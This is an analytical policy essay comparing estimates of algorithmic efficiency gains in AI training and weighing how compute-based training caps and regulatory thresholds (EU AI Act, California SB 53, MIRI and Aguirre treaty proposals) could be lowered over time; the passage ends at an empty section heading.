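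The scale sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula predicts fairly similar WinoGrande results for the two models, 83 and 93 percent, but harder benchmarks show a larger gap between them, and the common scale preserves that gap.

To get from capability to algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assume that

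C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They need k first. They estimate it from families of models that one developer trained in several sizes using the same methods and data, so that compute is the main thing that varies. Only three families had enough public data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points.

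With k in hand, they can subtract the contribution of compute from each leading model's capability. What remains, b, rose by 0.297 points a year. To get the same increase from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This gives an estimate of a factor of about 6 per year. The calculation leaves out models known to be distilled, because their own training compute understates the compute used to produce them.

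The scale also gives a more direct estimate of how much progress would continue under a compute cap. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. If 0.3 of that came from better methods, more than half of the improvement would have continued with training compute frozen. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a gain of 1.05 points that would have taken about three and a half years at a fixed amount of compute. These estimates also rely on the earlier assumptions that the pace of research stays the same and that savings are equal at every level of compute.

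### Why the range runs from 1 to 50

The figure of 6 is the middle of a very wide range, 1 to 50, and most of the uncertainty comes from k. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of 4 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 10. The original LLaMA has a k of 0.18, which gives a factor of 5 (2 to 10), and LLaMA 3.1 has a k of only 0.12, which gives a factor of 20 (7 to 50). The overall range runs from the bottom of the lowest interval to the top of the highest.

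Small changes in k matter so much because k affects the calculation twice. If extra compute adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Each point of capability also takes more compute to gain, so the same improvement in methods saves more compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The average is based on only twelve models, so dropping one family would change the answer a good deal.

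Other approaches in the same work give different rates. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from model families, gives 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This narrower interval is misleading, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the approach attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Including distilled models gives about 5. Epoch AI's review also lists a direct comparison from this work between models of similar capability, with a central estimate of 10 and a range of 2 to 400.

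All these versions reduce a model's abilities to one number, although some models are better at code and others at images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. The method also needs published or estimated compute figures, which are scarce for the newest closed models. These weaknesses don't all bias the estimate in the same direction, so it is hard to say whether 6 is too high or too low.

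### Estimates since then

In the February review, Ho raises his best guess for algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. He says this is a judgment that might change from day to day. He raised it to try to account for training after the first large run, which the published estimates capture badly. Early reasoning models seem to have brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, but developers publish too little about the compute they use at this stage for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly trend. He also suspects that better data accounts for much of the measured progress.

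One of his examples suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the 2020 model GPT-3, yet it scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 2 to 5 a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute. In 2025, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

Other sources give similar rates. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. It also quotes a study that used prices to estimate a rate of about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The essay describes these two figures and Epoch AI's eight-month halving as independent. Their agreement is encouraging, but Amodei gives no calculation, and prices may have fallen partly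 because models became cheaper to run, not just cheaper to train.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and measured how much compute individual changes saved. Epoch AI puts the resulting efficiency gain at 2.23 times a year for models trained with around 10^23 FLOP. Experiments can separate the effects of changes that happen together in the industry, but these used less than 10^18 FLOP each, so the figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The results also suggest that much of the gain depends on training at large scale.

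The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the reduction in compute needed to reproduce what an earlier model could do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, reports that estimates in the literature range from 3 to 60 times a year, and the 60 is for catch-up progress. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no newer estimate of the yearly rate as of mid-September 2026.

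A regulator can be fairly confident that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold a year, but that is too vague to set a schedule. Ho's 80 percent interval implies a reduction of 8-fold to 125,000-fold over three years. To hold capability constant over that period, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to somewhere between about 10^26 and just under 10^22. The table lists the main estimates as yearly factors, with halving times converted where necessary.

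| Study | Method | Period | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Statistical fit to ImageNet results | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law with yearly progress, fitted to text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%), later 1.5–64 |
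| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Joint benchmark scale, k from three LLaMA families | To 2025 | 6 | 1–50 (span of three 95% intervals) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Same scale, k from all models | To 2025 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Same scale, models with the best methods at each date | To 2025 | 9 | 3–40 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgment from earlier estimates, including later training | As of February 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

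## Why do the estimates differ so much, and which rate matters for a cap?

Central estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than 2 times to about 60 times a year. Poor data explains part of that spread, but researchers also measured different things. Their results depend on how good a model they tried to match, whether somebody had already built one that good, how much compute the models used, and which improvements they counted.

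### The level of performance

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a target that Erdil and Besiroglu thought too easy. Erdil and Besiroglu used their own statistical model to estimate halving times at five levels of accuracy, to see how much the target matters. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly with its first guess, about 63 percent for AlexNet. The last column shows the halving times as yearly factors.

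| Accuracy to be matched | Halving time of compute (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000 |

For accuracy targets between 60 and 84 percent, the choice of target changes the yearly factor by less than a factor of two. The result at 88 percent is too high to be a believable pace of research. An old method may need almost unlimited compute to match the best recent networks, because the amount of data also limits accuracy. The fitted values imply that a network built with 2012 methods and trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images could never exceed about 86 percent, however long it trained. Near such a limit, even a modest improvement in methods looks like an enormous saving in compute.

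Hernandez and Brown similarly observed that the progress that first makes a capability possible is equivalent to an "astronomically larger" saving in compute than any measured afterwards. They suggest that efficiency at a task may often improve faster before anyone has managed the task than after, and that their 44-fold figure may strongly understate progress in image recognition.

### Catching up with an existing model

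Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models when compute stays the same. Measuring it directly would require a very large training run using outdated methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

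The estimate of 60 times a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by MIRI's Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, Scher picked out each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to find how fast the compute requirement fell.

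| Index score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly factor | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 17 | 8 |
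| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 11 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 5.7 | 0 |

Scher weighted each line by how much he trusted it. The weighted average of the slopes is 57 times a year, rounded to 60 in the title, and the median slope is 16 times a year. Considering other evidence as well, he expects about 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

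The weighted average depends heavily on the row for a score of 45, without which it falls from 57 to about 25. The line for that score starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute, according to a rougher estimate that the main analysis leaves out. Scher acknowledges that training methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

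The rate for a score of 20 is probably the most reliable. It is based on eight models over 28 months, and the first, GPT-4, scores 21.5, close to the target. GPT-4 also starts the lines for 5, 10 and 15, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. Those lines start with a training run much larger than the score required, which makes the later fall in compute look steeper. The compute needed to match GPT-4 itself appears to have fallen by a factor of about 9 a year.

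Scher's choices about what to include also affect the result. He kept only models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate with reasonable confidence, which removes many closed ones. Including OpenAI's o1, for instance, would have made the line for Grok 3's level less steep, because o1 reached that level earlier and perhaps with less compute. The compute figures mostly omit training after the first large run, although the scores include its benefits. Scher believes this later training adds less than 10 percent to the compute for the great majority of the models. Reasoning models are scored at their highest setting, and the figures also exclude the compute they use to answer. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because a few compute entries were wrong.

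A critic who replied to the post argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were largely responsible for the result, since their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method was too sensitive. The critic also thought it overstated catch-up, because later models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, some have probably seen the test questions, and more of them reason at length before answering.

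As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or roughly 46-fold per year. Part of the gain came from longer answers, since the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens on the benchmarks. But the two base models, before reasoning training, were also close in ability, which suggests that much of the saving did not depend on longer answers.

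Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year some developer would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction, but expected real ability to catch up more slowly than the scores. A factor of 3 a year therefore looks too low for catch-up in this period, but the evidence for a factor of 60 is weak.

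### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for language models. They replaced the modern parts of a small transformer with older ones, usually one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

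The team then included published estimates for changes it had not tested: a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale-dependent improvements, which save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The team trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before the transformer, at sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the typical training run of 2017 gives 77 times less. Removing the improvements made to transformers since 2017 raised the compute requirement by about the same factor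 at every size, so those savings do not seem to depend on scale.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law implied that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the old advice wasted a small share of compute in small runs and a larger share as runs grew.

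Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, the early transformer cuts compute by a factor of 352 relative to the LSTM, the new rule for parameters and data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total when counted in doublings. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving over the same decade might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. The current version of the paper puts progress at 2.1 times a year for the larger runs, slightly below the 2.23 that Epoch AI quoted.

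Extrapolating from tiny networks is a serious weakness, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is 25 percent larger or smaller. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Ho and colleagues had let the slopes in their own statistical model change over time and found the effect negligible. But hardly anyone has trained an old design with a lot of compute, so published results may contain too little evidence to reveal such an effect.

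If savings do depend on scale, no single yearly factor is right for every cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments as showing savings of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to 8-fold and 98-fold savings. A regulator who applied the frontier rate to a much lower cap would tighten it more than necessary.

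The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is above the size to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so it is not low in this sense. Developers working at that cap would get nearly the full benefit of the transformer. The draft leaves training below 10^22 FLOP unregulated, and even that threshold is a million times the compute of the runs in which progress looked slow.

A fixed cap would also remove some of the progress that researchers measure when runs keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same design every year with more compute. The design's efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Because the design never changes, the apparent improvement would stop once the runs stopped growing.

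### What counts as algorithmic

Much of the progress that people call algorithmic comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 to train small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while newer designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

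Small experiments may exaggerate the importance of data. Patel and Han think careful selection helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from mediocre text as well. If so, better data, unlike the transformer, would give developers under a low cap a larger share of the gains. Patel and Han also point out that most of these collections are drawn from the same archive of web pages, so this kind of progress may run out unless developers find or generate new material.

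Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes a similar case but sees some recent exceptions, such as new network designs at DeepSeek and Google. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, is a mixed case. It needed new algorithms, but it became practical partly because models trained on better data now solve enough problems at the start to earn some reward.

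Distillation produces some of the largest measured savings. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives a saving of more than 30-fold. Aguirre's accounting rule would add the teacher's compute, which would bring DistilBERT's total to 103 percent of BERT's and eliminate the saving.

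The 2025 benchmark study left distilled models out of its main catch-up estimate. Scher objects to excluding them because developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. Developers also seldom disclose distillation, so the exclusion is hard to apply consistently.

Training after the first large run causes a similar mismatch, because it affects test scores but its compute is often missing from the estimates. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the rate for a score of 50 rose to more than 10^16 times a year. Epoch AI traces one such absurd result to GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 244 million in a year.

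Training aimed at benchmarks can also look like greater efficiency. The Artificial Analysis index included many tasks that require software tools. Hardly anyone trained models for those tasks in 2023, which partly explains why the older models score badly. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks accounting for this should reduce the estimates only slightly, since the newer models have also improved at tasks outside the tests.

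### A cap against a known danger

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help people make biological weapons, and governments want to stop anyone from training another model that can. They need to know the smallest training run that could produce one, and the catch-up rate is how fast that run shrinks. After two years, the run would take about 10^25 FLOP if it shrank by a factor of 3 a year, 2.5 × 10^23 at a factor of 20, and 3 × 10^22 at a factor of 60.

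Better designs and better data both count towards this rate, but whether to include distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, depends on the developer. A law-abiding developer who must count the teacher's compute gains nothing from distillation under the cap. But someone training in secret needs only enough chips for the student, provided they can get the teacher's outputs. A regulator looking for secret runs should therefore include distillation in the rate, unless secret developers can't get outputs from the dangerous model or others like it.

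Longer reasoning should probably count too. Scher cites research in which language models produced working software attacks for about $24 each, so someone intent on serious harm could easily afford the extra computation. Gains that exist only on benchmarks should not count, because a model that matches a dangerous model's test scores may still be unable to do the dangerous task.

The past rate could be too high for a world with a cap. Between 2023 and 2025, developers catching up could read new research and train on the outputs of leading models, but governments with a cap might restrict both. Catch-up may also slow once developers have found the easiest ways to save compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 (2019) at text prediction had fallen 700-fold by 2026, which is only about 2.5-fold a year.

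Even so, a regulator has good reason to plan for a rate above the middle of the range, because a cap that is too loose is harder to correct than one that is too tight. Barnett points out that other countries may be unable to verify that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted, and a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

### A cap against capabilities nobody has reached

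For a cap meant to prevent new capabilities, the relevant rate is frontier progress, or how much the best developer can improve a model each year without exceeding the cap. Most central estimates of this rate are between 3 and 10 times a year. It should not include distillation. As Epoch AI notes, if the largest existing model used 10^25 FLOP, distilling it makes its abilities available with less compute but does not give anyone greater abilities for the same 10^25 FLOP.

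The published rates could be too high or too low. They come from a period when training runs were growing, so they may include savings from scale that developers would not get under a fixed cap. But if Hernandez and Brown are right that progress is often faster before a capability first appears, rates measured on familiar tests will be too low for the capabilities that worry regulators most.

Which rate applies also depends on whether the cap is above or below existing models. Developers at Aguirre's cap would have had no more capable model to learn from, so the frontier rate would have applied immediately. Under the MIRI draft's much lower cap, developers would first spend time catching up with existing models.

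Suppose the best existing models took 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundred times the MIRI cap. If the compute needed to match them fell 20-fold a year, developers under the cap would catch up in about 18 months. If it fell 3-fold a year, they would need a little over four years. They would reach new capabilities only after that, at the slower frontier rate. If the existing models are safe, the catch-up period gives governments extra time. But if one of them is already dangerous, the catch-up rate determines how long the cap can keep others from reproducing it.

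### Finding out too late

Researchers can measure either rate only after developers have released enough models. Scher's lines for scores of 50 and above include two models each and cover less than two months, so he gives them no weight. Those were the highest scores in the data and the ones a regulator would most want to know about.

Secrecy makes the delay worse. Laboratories seldom publish their best methods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. They ask AI companies to publish the training compute of new models and call for efficiency estimates at several scales. A government could legally require companies to publish training compute, but it would still learn about a new method only after a laboratory had used it. The laboratory itself may not know how much the method saves until it trains a large model, because, as Gundlach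 and colleagues warn, an improvement whose benefits grow with compute can look unimpressive in small tests.

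## Who could lower a threshold, and by what rule?

A regulator who learns of a better training method can respond only if someone has the legal power to change the threshold. The European Commission has that power, and California has ordered a yearly review of its definitions. Neither appears to have lowered a threshold so far, and the wording of both laws makes an increase more likely. Proposals for caps name bodies that could lower the limit but give them little guidance on how to choose the new figure.

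### Powers in existing law

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary law that it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can object within three months, but neither has to vote in favour. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) points out that the threshold can move in either direction.

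Heim and Koessler argue that the Act implies the threshold should rise over time. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models. They take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, since the definition would otherwise have specified a date. On that reading, better algorithms give the Commission little reason to lower the threshold. If every developer's methods improve equally, the most advanced models are still the ones trained with the most compute, and that amount is growing.

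Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. These decisions let the Commission correct the worst misclassifications without changing the threshold, but someone must first notice that a small model is unusually capable.

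The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The first substantive amendment of the AI Act came into force on 27 July and left the rules for general-purpose models to apply as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is no reliable confirmation that the Commission has designated any model below the threshold.

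An outdated threshold now has practical consequences. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

American law gives regulators less power to change thresholds. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, so that they keep applying to models at the frontier. The first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can change the figure of 10^26. New York's amendment of March 2026 left the number in the RAISE Act unchanged. Amending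 a statute is a slow way to correct a figure that may be severalfold out of date within a year.

### Why triggers may go up

Most of the pressure on existing thresholds comes from the growing number of models above them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval, median 165), up from about 30 in April 2025. For 10^26 FLOP, the level in the California and New York laws, it forecasts 45 to 148 models, up from two.

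Kumar and Manning's forecast starts from the total compute that developers use for AI each year. According to one published analysis, this total was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the compute used for well-known models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. They gave the lower rate three times as much weight as the higher one, which results in growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that training released models takes 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the largest used about 90 percent of the training compute.

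The forecast could overstate or understate a regulator's workload. The workload could be smaller because developers will offer some of these models only in China, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. It could be larger because the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, and companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties. The projection also depends on spending trends that could change. Even so, a regulator with capacity for 30 models could manage only if the actual number fell far below the forecast.

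This growth comes from developers using more compute, not from better algorithms. It gives the regulator a reason to raise the threshold while algorithmic progress gives a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler add that better algorithms can also be a reason to raise it, because smaller companies and university groups then find it worthwhile to train models of a regulated size, and so face the same paperwork as larger developers.

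A threshold could instead move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. That suits a regulator who wants to examine the newest models, but it lets the capability of models below the threshold rise quickly. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, the largest runs grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the threshold would reach 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. To keep catching models as capable as those it caught at the start, it would have to be about 1,700 times lower than that, at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

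Lawmakers can avoid part of this conflict by using several thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues describe a 2024 American proposal for registration and benchmark tests at lower levels of compute, and a safety plan and permit at higher levels. The lower threshold could then fall as a given capability requires less compute, while the higher one rises with the size of the largest training runs.

A cap on training compute cannot be tied to the size of the largest run. If the law prohibits training above C operations, the largest lawful run is C, so a cap set equal to the largest run would never move. A cap set at a tenth of that run would shrink tenfold at every review, however much or little algorithms had improved. Someone has to decide how far the cap should fall, or choose a measure of progress that the cap does not control.

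### Who would lower a cap?

Anthony Aguirre proposes that a new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, set and adjust compute limits. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would negotiate its founding agreement. Under the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, the agency would settle the limits in discussion with member countries, and the limits would then be legally binding in each of them. The agency could lower the cap "to compensate for better algorithms". It could also raise the cap if that were safe, but Aguirre suggests this might require something like provable guarantees, which is much stronger evidence than it would need to lower the cap. He does not propose a voting rule, a timetable or a method for measuring how much algorithms have improved.

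The MIRI draft has a more detailed procedure. A Director-General heads its technical body and normally proposes changes to the thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change them immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Every Council member holds a veto, and the initial members are the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term and can recall them.

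The emergency power addresses one of the main worries about algorithmic progress, that a single discovery could make a cap several times too high within months. But after thirty days, the old, higher threshold returns unless both governments agree to the new one. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could issue the same change again. It also gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, which might allow one government to end an emergency reduction early.

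A veto on lowering the cap would do limited damage, because Scher and colleagues would let either the American or the Chinese inspectors refuse approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. If China blocked lowering the cap to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the American inspectors could still reject every run above that level, in either country. The technical body could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. But nobody would inspect runs below 10^22 FLOP, so if one government vetoed lowering that threshold, the other would have neither remedy.

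Other proposals rely on experts. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the Campaign for AI Safety suggested to a United Nations advisory body in 2023 that governments ban training above 10^24 FLOP and revise the figure as safety research advanced and "if models become smaller". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel meet regularly and revise the limits, with regulators able to act quickly on its advice. It cites the Commission's delegated acts as a model for this.

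These procedures share a weakness in that the threshold stays the same if nobody acts. A fixed cap permits more capable models every month as algorithms improve. Negotiators could instead write yearly reductions into the treaty and require agreement to stop them. A single veto would then keep the reductions going, whereas under the MIRI draft it blocks them.

### How closely should a cap follow algorithms?

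Lowering the threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress keeps the permitted capability constant, but the danger from that capability may change. Heim and Koessler note that models people had feared may turn out to be harmless, defenders may learn to use AI at least as well as attackers do (for instance in computer security), and institutions may get better at handling accidents and misuse. Any of these would justify a slower reduction or even an increase.

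They conclude that algorithmic progress sets an upper limit on how quickly a threshold may need to fall. This seems too strong, because they also expect that malicious actors could become more numerous or more skilled. A model of unchanged capability would then become more dangerous, and the threshold would have to fall faster than algorithms improve. The pace of algorithmic progress is a sensible starting point, but the regulator has to adjust it up or down for changes outside the laboratories.

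Heim and Koessler also think the regulator should consider the finished product, not just the model that comes out of the first large training run. Fine-tuning and other later improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for improvements that nobody has invented yet. If regulators treated that factor of ten as a general margin for error and never adjusted the threshold, a sixfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency would use it up in about 15 months.

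They advise regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. California's review is yearly, and the AI Act sets no interval for changing its threshold.

### Four rules for choosing the new number

The simplest rule is to let experts at an agency or on a panel set the threshold after reviewing new models, laboratory reports and intelligence reports. They can react to a breakthrough, allow for better defences and ignore a misleading benchmark result. But developers and governments will lobby them, and experts who disagree about whether algorithms improve 3-fold or 20-fold a year can justify very different thresholds. Discretion also makes it hard for companies to plan large training runs. Bertuzzi sees the same tension in the EU between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable.

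A treaty or statute can set a fixed schedule that divides the cap by the same factor r each year, so that an initial cap of C becomes C / r^t after t years. Everyone knows the cap years ahead, and nobody has to win a vote to lower it. But the drafters have to choose r by guessing how quickly algorithms will improve, and the cap won't fall any faster if someone makes an advance as large as the transformer.

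A formula could base the new cap on measured efficiency gains instead of a guess. If researchers estimate that methods are now G times as efficient as when the original cap, C, began, the new cap is C / G. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a version of this in which regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. They reject using such tests as the main threshold because no set of tests covers every danger, but they think the tests are good enough to show how fast the compute requirement is falling. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they leave the choice of tests to further research.

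The result could depend heavily on which models regulators compared. The 11-fold saving between Alibaba's two Qwen models would have cut Aguirre's cap from 10^27 FLOP to 9 × 10^25 in a single step. With the 2.7-fold yearly rate from text prediction instead, the cap would have fallen by a little under half over the same seven and a half months. Comparisons like the Qwen one measure catch-up progress, so they would probably tighten a cap too fast if it were meant to prevent capabilities that nobody has reached.

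The formula also gives developers a reason to hide their progress. A company that publishes an unusually efficient model lowers the cap for everyone, itself included. To avoid this, it could keep the method secret or make the model underperform on the tests. A regulator would therefore need mandatory reports from developers. The MIRI draft already requires some reports, along with copies of the model on request. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the technical body "(somewhat) up to date" with any progress made despite the bans.

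In principle, a threshold stated in effective compute needs no adjustment as algorithms improve. The law fixes the permitted effective compute at C, and a developer whose methods are e times as efficient as those of the base year may use only C / e operations. Heim and Koessler therefore rate effective compute as needing less frequent updates than training compute.

A threshold in effective compute differs from the efficiency-adjusted formula because each developer's own methods determine its limit. Suppose the cap began at 10^27 FLOP, and one company's methods have since become 10 times as efficient while another's have become only 3 times as efficient. If regulators measure an overall gain of 5, the formula allows both companies 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The first can then reach an effective compute of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the original cap, while the second is held to 6 × 10^26, well below it. A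 threshold in effective compute would allow the first company 10^26 FLOP and the second 3.3 × 10^26, so both could train equally capable models.

Applying effective compute is much harder, because developers can measure it only after training. That may be tolerable for a trigger, since a company can notify the regulator then. Under a cap, a developer could discover that it had broken the law only once the prohibited model existed. It could forecast effective compute from smaller runs, but the forecasts would be too low for methods whose savings grow with scale. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using the metric for now. They hope that researchers will eventually agree on a standard basket of benchmarks, so that effective compute becomes something like GDP per head for AI.

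The table compares the rules for a cap that starts at C.

| Rule | Cap after t years | What the regulator has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert discretion | Whatever the agency decides | Depends on the experts | Delay, lobbying and disagreement |
| Fixed schedule | C / r^t | The future rate of progress | Errors compound |
| Efficiency-adjusted formula | C / G | How much efficiency has improved overall | Late or distorted measurements |
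| Effective-compute threshold | C / e for each developer | How efficient each developer's methods are | Known only after training |

### What a wrong rate costs

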